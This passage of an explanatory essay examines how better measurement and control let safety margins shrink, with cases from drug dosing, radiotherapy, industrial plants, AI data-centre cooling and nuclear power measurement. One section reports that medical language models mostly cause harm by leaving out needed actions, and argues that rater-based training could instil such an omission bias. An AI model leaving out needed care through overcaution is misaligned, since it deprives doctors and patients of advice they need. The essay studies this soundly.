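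These trials also suggest how a machine could recalculate the margin. Among people over 80 on 60 mg of edoxaban, the middle half had drug levels from 29.5 to 72.0, a 2.4-fold range. This is outside variation, but a system could reduce it by measuring each patient's drug level and adjusting the dose to reach a target. Finding the right target would still require a trial, and someone would have to decide how many bleeds are as bad as one stroke.

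### Capped doses of chemotherapy

Oncologists usually set a chemotherapy dose by the patient's body surface area. A common formula multiplies height in centimetres by weight in kilograms, divides by 3,600, and takes the square root. Someone who is 175 cm tall and weighs 120 kg has a surface area of 2.42 square metres. Many doctors have capped the figure at 2 square metres, for fear of poisoning large patients. With the cap, this patient gets 17% less than the full dose.

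The American Society of Clinical Oncology advises against limiting cancer drug doses because a patient is obese. Its 2012 guideline reported that up to 40% of patients with obesity received limited doses not based on their actual weight. *Appropriate Systemic Therapy Dosing for Obese Adult Patients With Cancer* (Griggs, Bohlke and colleagues, 2021), which updates that guideline, again recommends full doses based on actual weight, and the same response to side effects as for any other patient.

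*Toxic effect of chemotherapy dosing using actual body weight in obese versus normal-weight patients* (Hourdequin, Schpero and colleagues, 2013) pooled earlier studies and found that patients with obesity who got full doses had no more toxic effects than other patients, and possibly fewer. The fear behind the cap therefore seems to be mistaken.

The evidence that caps shorten lives is less certain. Colleoni, Li and colleagues studied women with breast cancer from earlier trials in *Relation between chemotherapy dose, oestrogen receptor expression, and body-mass index* (2005). Women with obesity were more likely to start on a reduced dose. Reduced doses were associated with worse survival among women whose tumours lacked oestrogen receptors, but not clearly among the others.

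Nobody assigned those doses at random, so confounding is possible here too. It may be a smaller problem than with blood thinners, because a cap depends on the patient's size rather than on how ill they look. But doctors may also have lowered doses for large patients with weak hearts or diabetes.

Chemotherapy's damage to blood cells shows up in tests within weeks, early enough for a doctor to lower the next dose, but an undertreated cancer may take years to return. It therefore makes sense to start with the full dose and require evidence for a reduction. A dosing program that learned from old prescriptions would instead reproduce the cap.

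### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

Insulin doses can also be harmful if they are too low or too high. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, while too much can make someone pass out within the hour. Many people with diabetes therefore let their blood sugar run somewhat high, especially before bed.

An automated insulin delivery system has a glucose sensor, a pump and a program that adjusts the dose every few minutes. In the widely used Control-IQ system, the program predicts blood sugar 30 minutes ahead. If the prediction is between 112.5 and 160 milligrams per decilitre, the pump delivers insulin at the rate the user's doctor set. Below that range it gives less insulin, and below 70 it stops. Above 160 it gives more, and above 180 it can add a correction dose.

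The pump gives only 60% of the calculated correction dose, and at most one correction an hour. Insulin can't be removed from the body and keeps working for hours, so the designers left an extra margin against low blood sugar, which causes harm faster than high blood sugar. They calculated a new margin for the machine but kept people's ranking of the two harms.

Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested the system in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, which had 168 participants. The comparison group used an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor. Time in the recommended glucose range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. Time below 70 fell by about 0.9 percentage points more with the automated system than in the comparison group.

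*A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025) followed 319 people for 13 weeks. Time in the target blood sugar range rose from 48% to 64% with the automated system and from 51% to 52% without it. Low blood sugar was rare in both groups.

A doctor who halves a dose of blood thinner lowers the risk of bleeding but raises the risk of clots. In type 1 diabetes, the pump reduced both low and high blood sugar because it made blood sugar vary less. If someone's blood sugar follows a bell curve with an average of 160 and a standard deviation of 60, it will be below 70 for 6.7% of the time and above 180 for 37%. A machine that cuts the standard deviation to 50 can lower the average to 150 and still reduce both figures, to 5.5% and 27%.

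This is the best case for recalculating a margin. The person kept their blood sugar high partly because they couldn't check it every five minutes or adjust their insulin while asleep, and the machine can do both. A program that chose between a full and a half dose of apixaban without measuring anything new wouldn't have that advantage.

### Language models that leave things out

Doctors and patients also ask language models for medical advice. A model can do harm by recommending the wrong thing or by failing to recommend the right one. *First, do NOHARM*, a benchmark from December 2025, measures both kinds of harm. It uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do.

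The worst of the 31 models in the benchmark gave advice that could cause severe harm in 22% of cases. Across the models, 77% of the harmful errors were omissions, in which a model left out something the patient needed. The best models were safer than generalist doctors who answered the same cases. Newer models may well make fewer omissions and fewer other harmful errors.

A model may leave out a test because it judged the test too risky or because it never considered it, so an omission isn't necessarily a sign of caution. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check whether the model considers the test when asked about it directly. But the result shows that a developer can't make a model safe just by making it recommend less. A model that told every patient to see a doctor would never suggest a dangerous drug, but it would be useless to a doctor asking what to do next.

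Training could also make the problem worse. People rating a model's answers can see a dangerous recommendation, but only those who know the medicine will notice when a needed one is missing. Raters may therefore penalize wrong actions more reliably than omissions. A model trained on such ratings would add a safety margin against wrong actions, even though nobody had deliberately chosen that margin. Scoring both kinds of error, as the benchmark does, would at least let developers measure it.

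## Radiotherapy margins cut after better imaging: two outcomes

Radiotherapy, like drug dosing, can do harm through too little or too much. The cancer may return if the beam misses part of the tumour, and nearby organs are damaged if it covers too much. Hospitals treat a rim of tissue around the target, called the *planning margin*, so that positioning errors don't leave the target underdosed. They choose its width deliberately, so it is more like an engineer's safety factor than a driver's habit. Several hospitals have cut the margin after getting better imaging and recorded what happened to their patients.

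### Van Herk's formula

The physicist Marcel van Herk and his colleagues worked out a widely used formula for the margin. Samadi Miandoab, Saramad and Setayeshi (2022), in *Target margin design through analyzing a large cohort of clinical log data*, give it as

margin = 2.5Σ + 0.7σ,

where Σ is the standard deviation of the systematic error and σ that of the random error. The aim is for the target to get at least 95% of the prescribed dose in 90% of patients.

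A systematic error here is one that repeats in every session of a patient's treatment. Suppose a man has gas in his rectum during the planning scan. The gas pushes his prostate forward and the beams are aimed there, but on most treatment days the prostate lies further back. The next patient's scan may be off in another direction, so staff can't apply the same correction to everyone. Σ measures how much these errors differ between patients. Random errors vary from session to session, for instance because the patient lies slightly differently on the couch each time.

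| Systematic error (Σ) | Random error (σ) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 2 mm | 6.4 mm |
| 2 mm | 1 mm | 5.7 mm |
| 1 mm | 2 mm | 3.9 mm |

Halving the random error cuts the margin by 0.7 mm, while halving the systematic error cuts it by 2.5 mm. Systematic error matters more because it shifts the dose the same way in every session, whereas random error blurs it. If the beam is 6 mm too far forward in one session out of twenty, the back of the prostate loses part of a twentieth of its dose. If that happens in all twenty sessions, the same cells get too little dose each time and may survive.

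The 2.5 comes from geometry. When an error follows the same bell curve in each of three directions, the total displacement is less than 2.5 standard deviations in 90% of patients. The 0.7 is smaller partly because the edge of a beam is never sharp, so a little more blurring makes little difference. A fuller version of the formula replaces 0.7σ with

β√(σ² + σ<sub>p</sub>²) − βσ<sub>p</sub>,

where σ<sub>p</sub> is the blur of the beam's own edge and β depends on the dose level that the hospital prescribes to. For lung tumours, Samadi Miandoab and colleagues set σ<sub>p</sub> at 6.4 mm and β at 0.84. A random error of 2 mm then adds only about 0.3 mm to the margin.

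Random errors average out only over many sessions. In a five-session treatment, random errors with a spread of 2 mm leave an average error with a spread of 0.9 mm, which acts like a systematic error.

Samadi Miandoab and colleagues applied the formula to the CyberKnife, a robot arm that moves the beam to follow a tumour as the patient breathes. Using records from 45 patients, they found that treatment still needed margins of about 4 to 5 mm in the lung and 5 mm in the abdomen. The arm's inaccuracy contributed little to these margins. Far more came from the software, because it has to estimate the tumour's position from markers on the patient's chest and predict where it will be a fraction of a second later.

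### Half the margin at UCLA

The best evidence that a smaller margin helps patients comes from MIRAGE, a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Guided vs Computed Tomography–Guided Stereotactic Body Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Kishan, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial. All 156 men with prostate cancer had the same dose in five sessions, with either computed tomography (CT) or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) guiding the beam.

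In the CT group, staff lined up each patient using a scan and X-ray images of markers implanted in the prostate. They then treated him without further checks, since delivering the beam usually took about four minutes. The margin was 4 mm. In the MRI group it was 2 mm, and the machine imaged the prostate four times a second throughout treatment. If more than 10% of the prostate moved outside a boundary 3 mm around it, the beam stopped automatically.

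The table shows how many men had moderate or worse (grade 2 or higher) side effects. The two-year figures come from *The Kilovoltage Intrafraction Monitoring Real-Time Prostate Cancer Image Guided Radiation Therapy Technology* (Keall, Booth and colleagues, 2026).

| Side effects | CT guidance, 4 mm | MRI guidance, 2 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Urinary, first 90 days | 43.4% | 24.4% |
| Bowel, first 90 days | 10.5% | 0% |
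| Urinary, late effects up to two years | 51% | 27% |
| Bowel, late effects up to two years | 9.5% | 1.4% |

Patients' own reports also showed less bowel decline in the MRI group. Between six months and two years after treatment, 42.3% of the CT group and 26.4% of the MRI group reported a clinically relevant decline in bowel function, according to MDedge. The urinary evidence is more mixed. In the first three months, doctors' ratings differed considerably between the groups, but about as many patients in each group reported a marked drop in their overall urinary score.

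Everyone knew which treatment each man was getting, which may have influenced the ratings. The trial took place at one hospital and closed at about half its planned size of 300 after an interim analysis found a large difference. Trials that stop early on a good result tend to overstate it, though the bowel and urinary differences have lasted.

### What made 2 mm possible

The 4 mm margin had to cover more than movement of the prostate. In a talk summarised in UroToday's *ASTRO 2024* (2024), Kishan put the allowance for movement at 3 mm or more. The rest was for positioning the patient and for errors in matching the MRI scan, which shows the prostate clearly, to the CT scan used for planning. If movement takes 3 mm, and the squares of the parts add up to the square of the total, as they do for independent errors in the general margin formula, the rest comes to about 2.6 mm. Even correcting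 perfectly for movement would then not have brought the margin down to 2 mm.

The MRI machine reduced the other errors too. Doctors could outline the prostate by matching one MRI scan to another, and staff could line up the beam with the prostate itself instead of with markers.

A Dutch group has calculated the margin that such monitoring supports. In *Influence of gating and drift correction on prostate cancer treatment margins*, Sijtsema, Grimbergen and colleagues (2026) analysed prostate movement in 93 patients on another MRI machine, which paused the beam and corrected for drift. They calculated margins of 1.2 mm from side to side and 2.3 mm in the other directions. The hospital adopted 2 mm in every direction, slightly less than the larger figure, because it considered the estimates conservative. About 89% of patients needed at least one drift correction, so a hospital that copied the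 2 mm margin without the monitoring would be taking a considerable risk.

Such a hospital might not notice its mistake for years. Courtney, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dosimetric Comparison of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Guided Versus Reduced Margin Computed Tomography*, drew up new plans with smaller margins for 16 patients from MIRAGE's CT group. Reducing the margin from 4 mm to 2 mm cut the typical volume getting the full dose from 99 to 73 cubic centimetres, and a standard model predicted 78% less rectal damage. The model's bladder estimates were too variable to be much use.

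These plans existed only on a computer, and they assumed that the beam would hit its target. But they suggest that much of the reduction in side effects comes from the smaller margin itself, whether or not the imaging is good enough to justify it. A hospital that cut its margin too far would see fewer side effects within weeks, and the relapses would come later. Courtney and colleagues warn that the margin has to reflect the actual uncertainties.

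### Whether the cancer came back

Neither the first MIRAGE report nor UroToday's account of the two-year results includes relapse rates. Two years would be too soon to judge them anyway, especially since 68% of the men also had hormone therapy, which can temporarily suppress prostate cancer.

Longer follow-up may still not show whether a smaller margin leads to more relapses. If 5% of men relapsed within five years with a safe margin and 10% with one that was too small, a trial the size of MIRAGE would have about four relapses in one group and eight in the other. It would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

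The automatic stop does not rule out a miss either. Its boundary is 3 mm from the prostate's planned position, but the margin is only 2 mm. The beam would stay on if the prostate sat 2.5 mm out of place, with one edge beyond the margin. This may do no harm, because the dose doesn't drop to zero at the edge of the margin and most such shifts are probably brief, but only relapse rates can confirm that.

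### Smaller margins and more relapses in Brussels

Engels, Soete and colleagues (2014) did measure relapses after small margins were used at a hospital in Brussels. They followed 50 men with prostate cancer for a median of about five years. Staff had used implanted markers to position each man every day. The first 25 men had margins of 3 mm at the sides, 4 mm from head to foot and 5 mm from front to back, while the next 25 had 6 mm in every direction. After five years, 74% of the first group and 96% of the second were free of *biochemical failure*, a rise in a blood protein (PSA) that suggests the cancer has returned.

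*Improvement in toxicity in high risk prostate cancer patients* (Sveistrup, Munck af Rosenschöld and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study from the same hospital, reports that men with daily image guidance and margins of 3 to 5 mm did worse than men with no such guidance and margins of 6 to 10 mm. This seems to have happened because the hospital cut the margin by more than it had cut the positioning error.

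The evidence is weak, however. The later study had 25 men in each group, so its percentages correspond to about six or seven failures against one, and a single patient more or fewer could change whether the difference is statistically significant. The study was also retrospective and compared consecutive groups, so the second 25 men may have benefited from more experienced staff or other changes in treatment, which the comparison of margins did not adjust for. A rise in PSA also doesn't show where the cancer returned. If it had spread elsewhere before treatment, a wider margin around the prostate would not have helped.

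Sveistrup and colleagues compared two groups of men treated at a Copenhagen hospital. The earlier group of 115 had margins of 1 to 2 cm. For the later group of 388, staff used markers to line up each patient and cut the margins to 5 to 7 mm. After three years, 86.0% of the earlier group and 90.3% of the later group had no biochemical failure, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate of moderate or worse bowel problems within two years fell from 57.3% to 5.8%.

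But Copenhagen's smaller margin was about the same as Brussels's larger one. Both results would make sense if, with daily alignment using markers, a margin of about 6 mm is enough but 4 mm is too small. The Copenhagen comparison is no more reliable than the Brussels one, because the hospital also changed its beam technique and raised the dose slightly, and most of the men had two years of hormone therapy. Still, a hospital that reduced its margin in steps, as the third answer recommends, could have gone from 2 cm to 6 mm with a large benefit. It would then have had to wait several years to find out whether 4 mm was too small.

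### What the markers missed

Markers show only their own positions, and the rest of the prostate may not move with them. Keall and colleagues, who developed a system for tracking markers with X-rays during treatment, acknowledge that markers can migrate and don't directly show the prostate changing shape. The prostate can also rotate, so that its centre is in the right place while one end is not. And if a doctor draws its edge in the wrong place on the planning scan, that mistake will recur in every session, even if the markers are perfectly aligned.

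The Brussels data provide weak evidence of this. Among men whose rectum was distended on the planning scan, 75% were free of biochemical failure after five years, compared with 89% of the others. The difference remained after Engels and colleagues adjusted for other factors. A full rectum can change the prostate's shape as well as its position, so the plan may have been wrong from the start for some of these men. Daily alignment could have corrected the position but not the shape.

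A hospital that made such an omission could apply Van Herk's formula to careful measurements and still end up with about half the margin it needs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital measures how well it lines up the markers and finds a systematic error of 1 mm and a random error of 1 mm. The formula gives a margin of 3.2 mm. But the hospital has left out another systematic error of 2 mm, which comes from outlining the prostate and from changes in its shape. The two systematic errors combine to 2.2 mm, so the correct margin is 6.3 mm. With a margin of 3.2 mm, only about a quarter of patients would meet the formula's standard, instead of 90%. Many of the others would miss it only at one edge, so far fewer than three quarters would relapse.

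Aligning the markers before treatment also doesn't show whether the prostate moves once the beam is on. In an Australian trial that Keall and colleagues describe, staff tracked markers throughout 240 treatment sessions and had to interrupt treatment and reposition the patient in 51% of them. The researchers estimated that the prostate got noticeably less than its planned dose in none of the sessions, but would have in 13 without tracking.

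That is about one session in twenty, which would rarely matter if the failures were spread across many patients, but would matter a good deal if the same few men kept moving. Tracking also lets staff notice such men and respond. A hospital that checks alignment only before treatment can't tell when to stop the beam.

MIRAGE's MRI group therefore had three advantages over the first Brussels group: the machine monitored the prostate during treatment, it could stop the beam, and its images reduced errors in both outlining and positioning. But MIRAGE counted side effects while the Brussels study counted relapses, so MIRAGE doesn't yet show that these advantages prevent relapses.

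The CT group in MIRAGE may be just as informative. Those men had markers, no monitoring during treatment and a 4 mm margin, much like the Brussels patients who did badly, but they also had MRI scans to help with outlining. If few of them relapse, either the small margin did not cause the poor results in Brussels or better outlining made up for it in MIRAGE.

Researchers are trying to get the same benefits without an MRI machine. A new trial uses 2 mm margins with CT guidance, plus either X-ray imaging with an automatic stop during treatment or a new plan for each session. *Impact of intrafraction fiducial tracking on planning target margins* (2025) found that markers moved less than 0.55 mm on average between X-ray checks, which suggests that ordinary machines may be able to support smaller margins. These machines would still track the markers rather than the prostate itself.

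### A new plan every day

A bladder changes size from day to day, so lining it up correctly does not ensure that the radiation covers all of it. Hospitals have traditionally used margins of up to 2 cm for bladder cancer. *Adaptive radiotherapy* instead adjusts the treatment plan to fit the patient's current anatomy, and AI has made this fast enough to do while the patient lies on the treatment couch.

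*Daily artificial intelligence-assisted adaptive small margin radiotherapy during trimodal therapy* (Blumenfeld, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at a hospital in Jerusalem. A CT scan shows the patient's anatomy that day, and an AI system outlines the bladder, rectum and bowel. A radiation oncologist corrects and approves the outlines. The software then calculates a new plan, and the oncologist chooses between it and the original. The session typically takes 19 minutes.

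The software calculated both plans each day for 37 patients, over 740 sessions in total. The table shows the number of sessions in which less than 98% of the target would have received at least 98% of its dose.

| | Original plan | New daily plan |
|---|---|---|
| First 26 patients: 0.5–1 cm margin for both plans | 115 of 520 (22%) | 5 of 520 (1%) |
| Next 11 patients: 0.8–1.5 cm for the original plan, 0.5–1 cm for the new one | 30 of 220 (14%) | 0 of 220 |

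A small margin with a new plan covered the target better than a large margin without one. In the second group, the new plans also exposed 92% less of the rectum and 58% less of the bowel to the full dose. These comparisons are fairer than the one in Brussels because both plans are for the same patient on the same day.

The Jerusalem team also reduced its margins gradually, starting with wider ones for the new plans and cutting them as it gained experience and saw that the target was still covered. In practice this is close to the third answer, though each doctor used their own judgement, with no limits agreed in advance. The median follow-up of 16 months is too short to say much about relapses, and there was no comparison group for them.

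The coverage figures also depend on the outlines. If the AI draws the bladder's edge in the wrong place and the oncologist approves it, the software can report that the plan covers the target when it doesn't. Catching such errors depends on how well people check the AI's work.

### Doctors who check the AI's outlines

The approved systems for daily replanning only assist clinicians. According to Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, qualified clinicians have to approve the outlines, and a physician and a medical physicist have to approve each new plan. At a hospital in Essen, the researchers tested how much protection the outline check provides.

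The researchers chose 13 small areas on the edges of bladder targets where two computer methods disagreed by more than 5 mm. Both methods used AI outlines of the bladder and rectum to carry the target over from one scan to another. Nearby landmarks, such as bone, showed where the edge belonged. Thirteen physicians then corrected the target outlines without knowing which method had produced them.

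In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards. On average, 70% of the original error remained. The most thorough physician left 43% of it, while one corrected essentially none. Physicians with more than two years' experience did somewhat better than newer ones.

Guberina and colleagues see this as automation bias, the tendency to go along with a computer's suggestion. But no physician in the test drew the target from scratch, so some may have been unable to see the true edge on these scans. Either way, the check removed less than a third of the error.

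The test deliberately used difficult areas, which made up only a small part of each target. With a 3 mm margin, five of the 13 areas would have been underdosed before correction and three after it. A 7 mm margin reduced that to one. Guberina and colleagues conclude that the bladder needs 7 mm, but the results for 5 and 7 mm differed by only one area.

How much the remaining error matters depends on whether it repeats. Suppose the AI's outlines have an error of 2 mm and 70% of it, or 1.4 mm, remains after physicians correct them. By van Herk's formula, this error alone requires a margin of 1.0 mm if it varies from day to day, but 3.5 mm if each patient has the same error in every session. Making a new plan every day turns many systematic errors into random ones, because a misleading planning scan no longer affects the whole treatment. But *Adaptive Radiotherapy in the Era of Image Guidance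 and Artificial Intelligence* (Srinivasan and Njeh, 2026) warns that an AI that always draws an edge too far in one direction could bias every session. If it did so for every patient, hospitals using the same software would share the error, and the formula would not allow for it.

Daily replanning also has less direct evidence than smaller margins do. Srinivasan and Njeh point out that MIRAGE tested better imaging with a smaller margin, not daily replanning. In a French trial of 132 people with throat cancer, weekly replanning improved neither saliva flow, the main outcome, nor two-year survival. Replanning also takes time, during which the anatomy can change again. At one hospital that replans with MRI, patients spend an average of 50 minutes on the treatment couch, according to *Prostate motion in magnetic resonance imaging-guided radiotherapy and its impact on margins* (2025). In Jerusalem,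 staff took another scan if a patient had been on the couch for more than ten minutes, which catches changes before treatment but not during it.

Srinivasan and Njeh recommend that hospitals test the AI on their own patients, keep the original plan ready as a fallback, and recheck the software after every update. As one check, they suggest comparing the AI's outlines with the versions physicians have edited. But the Essen results show that this comparison can understate the AI's error. If the AI is 10 mm off and the physician corrects only 3 mm, the comparison will record an error of 3 mm, and a margin based on it will be too small. To measure the full error, some physicians would have to outline the target before seeing the AI's version.

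## Industrial plants: what happens to the slack that better control frees

When a chemical plant or power station runs closer to a limit, its owner earns more, while workers and neighbours share the risk. This differs from a hospital narrowing a planning margin, where the patient who bears the risk also gets the benefit. Better control allows a plant to run closer to its limits but doesn't require it, so someone has to decide how to use the slack.

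### Moving closer to the limit

The operator in the opening example may run a unit at up to 400 °C but holds it at 380. Those 20 degrees are the back-off. Engineers could arrive at them, and later reduce them, like this (the numbers are invented):

1. They record how far the temperature swings around its target, and find a standard deviation of 8.6 degrees.
2. They decide that it may exceed 400 °C for 1% of the time.
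3. The general margin formula uses 2.33 standard deviations for a 1% risk, so the target must be 2.33 × 8.6 = 20 degrees below the limit, at 380.
4. They install a better controller, which halves the standard deviation to 4.3 degrees. With the target still at 380, the temperature almost never exceeds 400.
5. They raise the target to 390, and the temperature again exceeds 400 for 1% of the time.

Suppose each extra degree raises output by 0.2%. All of that gain comes from step 5, and the company could stop after step 4 or carry out only part of step 5.

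| Controller and target | Share of time above 400 °C | Extra output | Time to reach 440 °C if cooling fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 380 °C | 1 in 100 | none | 30 minutes |
| New, 380 °C | 1 in 600,000 | none | 30 minutes |
| New, 385 °C | 1 in 4,100 | 1% | 27.5 minutes |
| New, 390 °C | 1 in 100 | 2% | 25 minutes |

The last column assumes that the temperature rises by 2 degrees a minute towards the hard limit. By the calculation in steps 1 to 3, the bottom row is exactly as safe as the top one. But that calculation leaves out cooling failures, and the operators now have five minutes less to deal with one. The unit also now depends on the new controller. If it goes offline and the old one takes over with the target still at 390, the temperature will be above 400 about 12% of the time until someone lowers the target.

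Engineers can estimate the swings before a plant has run. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity-based dynamic performance assessment for model predictive control with Gaussian noise*, calculate how strongly a controller reacts to small changes, then trace how noise in the process and the sensors travels around the control loop. If the noise follows a bell curve, this gives the spread of each variable and so the back-off it needs. Some limits need no back-off. Gracia and colleagues tighten the limits on a reactor's condition but not those on its inputs, because a valve that is fully open can't open any further.

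The back-off that minimizes cost can be large. Lu, Kumar and Zavala (2020), in *MPC Controller Tuning using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, simulated the heating and cooling of a university campus, where a controller fills and empties two water tanks to avoid buying electricity when it is expensive. Its demand forecasts are imperfect, so the tanks sometimes overflow or run dry. A reserve at the top and bottom of each tank prevents this, but too large a reserve leaves most of the tank unused. Across 81 simulations of a full year, the lowest cost came from keeping the chilled-water tank between about 40% and 60% full and the hot-water tank between about 20% and 80%.

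The cost had more than one low point, so a company that shrank the reserve a little at a time and stopped when costs began to rise could have missed the lowest one.

### When a margin costs more than the violations

Some drugs are antibodies that hamster cells produce in a tank. The cells attach sugar chains to the antibodies, and regulators require the share of antibodies with one form of sugar chain, G0, to stay within a set range. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty*, simulated a plant that runs most economically at the bottom of that range, 35%. If the share falls below 35%, the manufacturer has to reject the product. A basic controller adjusts the glucose in the cells' feed to hold the share at 35%, but disturbances keep pushing it above or below that level.

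The paper compares this controller with two improved versions. One adds a predictive filter, a program that changes the controller's command only if it predicts a violation a short time ahead. The other adds the same filter and keeps a margin from the limit. The average economic loss includes the cost of violations and the cost of operating away from the optimum.

| Version | Average loss | Violations of the limit |
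|---|---|---|
| Basic controller | 1.43 | frequent |
| Predictive filter, no margin | 1.06 | less severe, but still frequent |
| Predictive filter with a margin | 1.28 | none |

The filter alone couldn't prevent violations, because its model was imperfect and nobody can predict a random disturbance. The margin prevented all of them but kept the plant so far from the optimum that it lost more money than the violations had cost.

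This ranking depends on the price of a violation. If violations accounted for half of the 1.06, raising that price by about 42% would have made the version with the margin the cheapest. If crossing the limit could cause an explosion instead of a wasted batch, only the version with the margin would be acceptable.

The margin was also too big. It was 0.1, against a limit of 1.67 on the rate at which the cells consume glucose. In a later run, Wang and colleagues let a program find the margin by trying slightly larger and smaller values and moving towards whichever gave the lower loss. The program settled on 0.026. The average loss was 0.53, compared with 1.34 for the basic controller under the same disturbances, and the G0 share seldom fell below 35%.

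The program then kept monitoring the cost. When Wang and colleagues made the disturbances 30% smaller, it detected the change and cut the margin to 0.021, and the loss fell to 0.38. The margin shrank by only about a fifth, perhaps because the simulation also included the controller's own random experimentation, which had not shrunk. This is pure recalculation, since no person set the starting margin or decided to change it when conditions improved. The program can also raise the margin when conditions get worse. But it responds only to costs that someone has included, and it has to cause some violations to learn what they cost.

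### Google's narrower range

Google took a more cautious approach to cooling its data centres. In 2016, its AI system recommended settings, and operators applied them by hand. By 2018, the AI was controlling the cooling directly, as described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the best one that met its safety constraints.

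Google held the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. The AI discarded any action it rated as low-confidence. It checked the rest against constraints the operators had written, and the local control system then checked them against its own constraints. Operators could take over at any time, which returned the plant to its ordinary rules.

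Even so, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute this to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. This plan is close to the third answer, although Google didn't publish what evidence it would require first.

The figures come from the company, which compared the AI with past performance, not with similar data centres running without it at the same time. The AI learned to use cold winter weather to produce colder water than usual, and the earlier version had taught operators to spread the load over more machines. Neither method obviously requires running closer to a dangerous limit. Better control can save money by finding better settings within the existing range, without reducing any safety margin.

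Google and DeepMind later tried the approach in buildings they did not run. In 2022, they reported that live experiments with the building-controls company Trane had saved about 9% and 13% of energy at two sites. They listed meeting the constraints among the main challenges. A site's operators know many of its limits from experience, and somebody has to write those down before an AI can stay within them.

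### Two per cent of a reactor

In the United States, a reactor's licence sets its maximum power. From 1974, the safety rules required owners to calculate how well the emergency cooling would work, assuming the reactor had been running at 102% of that maximum. The extra 2% allowed for errors in measuring the power. Because the rules required this margin, owners couldn't reduce it on their own.

Nuclear plant operators measure a reactor's power mainly from the flow of water into its steam generators. The traditional instrument is a venturi, a narrow section of pipe where the drop in pressure indicates the flow. In the 1990s, manufacturers began offering ultrasonic meters that they said were much more accurate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded in June 2000 with *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models*, a rule that let plant owners use a margin of less than 2% for measurement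 error if they could justify it.

Before changing the rule, the NRC looked for the reason behind the 2% allowance but found none for the number itself. In a 1973 draft, the allowance was for instrument error. In the final text, it was for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggests that there were others, but the record doesn't explain the change. The NRC asked the public whether the 2% also covered anything else. Nobody named anything, and the NRC concluded that it had been for measurement error alone. The six commenters were four utilities, the industry's trade association and a company that made the meters, so none of them had much reason to look hard for another purpose.

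The NRC's stronger argument was that other cautious assumptions in the calculation added far more margin than the 2% did. Experiments since 1974 suggested that these assumptions made the predicted temperature of the fuel's metal cladding hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit too high. Changing the reactor's power by 1% changed the predicted temperature by only about 15 °F (8 °C).

If a plant can measure its power to within 0.5%, it no longer needs the full 2% allowance, and the NRC can raise its licensed power by the remaining 1.5% (NRC, 2007). The highest power in the safety calculation stays at about 102% of the original licence, but the reactor now normally runs at 101.5% instead of 100%, just as the chemical unit moved from 380 to 390 °C.

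The trade association argued that a lower chance of exceeding the power assumed in the calculation meant better safety overall. The NRC did not accept this as a general rule, noting that when plants use the change to raise their power, their overall safety margin may shrink, though probably only slightly. Owners could use the slack in other ways, such as relaxing the requirements for emergency pumps or loading the fuel differently. They could also keep the full 2%, which would make a plant with a better meter safer than before.

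### The better instrument was wrong

At Byron, a station with two reactors in Illinois, the operator used an ultrasonic meter to correct the readings from its venturi flow meters. Exelon's *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded Due to Inaccuracies in Feedwater Ultrasonic Flow* (2004) reports that the ultrasonic meter read too low. This made the calculated power too low, so operators exceeded 100% when they raised the reactors to what looked like full power. In the worst case, the two units were 2.62% and 1.88% above their licensed power. They may have been running too high since May 2000, and the company did not reduce their power until August 2003.

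Exelon at first traced the error to pressure pulses in the water, which added noise to the meter's signal. It later called that explanation incomplete and also blamed a lack of questioning by staff, who had not used a diagnostic tool that could have revealed the noise.

The first estimates were too low. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 1, 2003* (2003) gives about 1.5% and 0.6% for the two Byron units, and up to 0.8% for a reactor at Braidwood, another Exelon station. The Byron figures rose after engineers measured the flow independently with a radioactive tracer, which showed that the old venturis had been accurate. Staff had been using the new meter to correct the venturis, so the disagreement between the two had looked like proof that the venturis needed correcting.

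This is a problem for anyone who recalculates a margin by checking a machine against a better instrument, because the check requires knowing which instrument is better. The meter's error was also systematic, so averaging more readings would not have removed it.

The same type of meter led to excess power at six nuclear plants, according to the NRC's *Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Assessment*. Plants that buy the same meter can share its flaws, and the NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* lists 30 American reactors that were using this type.

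In September 2007, the NRC suspended its approval of the meter for new uses. One reason was that the manufacturer had calibrated it in a laboratory and assumed the results would hold in a working plant. The NRC kept its approval of a competitor's ultrasonic meters, so the episode doesn't rule out better measurement.

It also did not come close to causing an accident. Exelon found that Byron would have met every safety criterion even at 102.62% power with another 2% added for measurement error. The NRC rated the safety significance low because the other cautious assumptions were still in place.

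The plants that exceeded their limits had kept the full 2% allowance and were using the meter for what the NRC calls power recovery. Deposits can build up in a venturi and make it read too high, so operators unknowingly run the plant below its licensed power. Correcting the reading with the ultrasonic meter lets them return to 100%. Byron's worst error took the reactor 0.62 percentage points beyond the power in its safety calculation. If a plant had already used 1.5 points of the allowance to raise output, the same error would have taken it about 2.2 points beyond. By the NRC's rule of thumb, that would add some 18 °C to the calculated cladding temperature. The other assumptions in the calculation could easily absorb this, but the overshoot would be more than three times as large.

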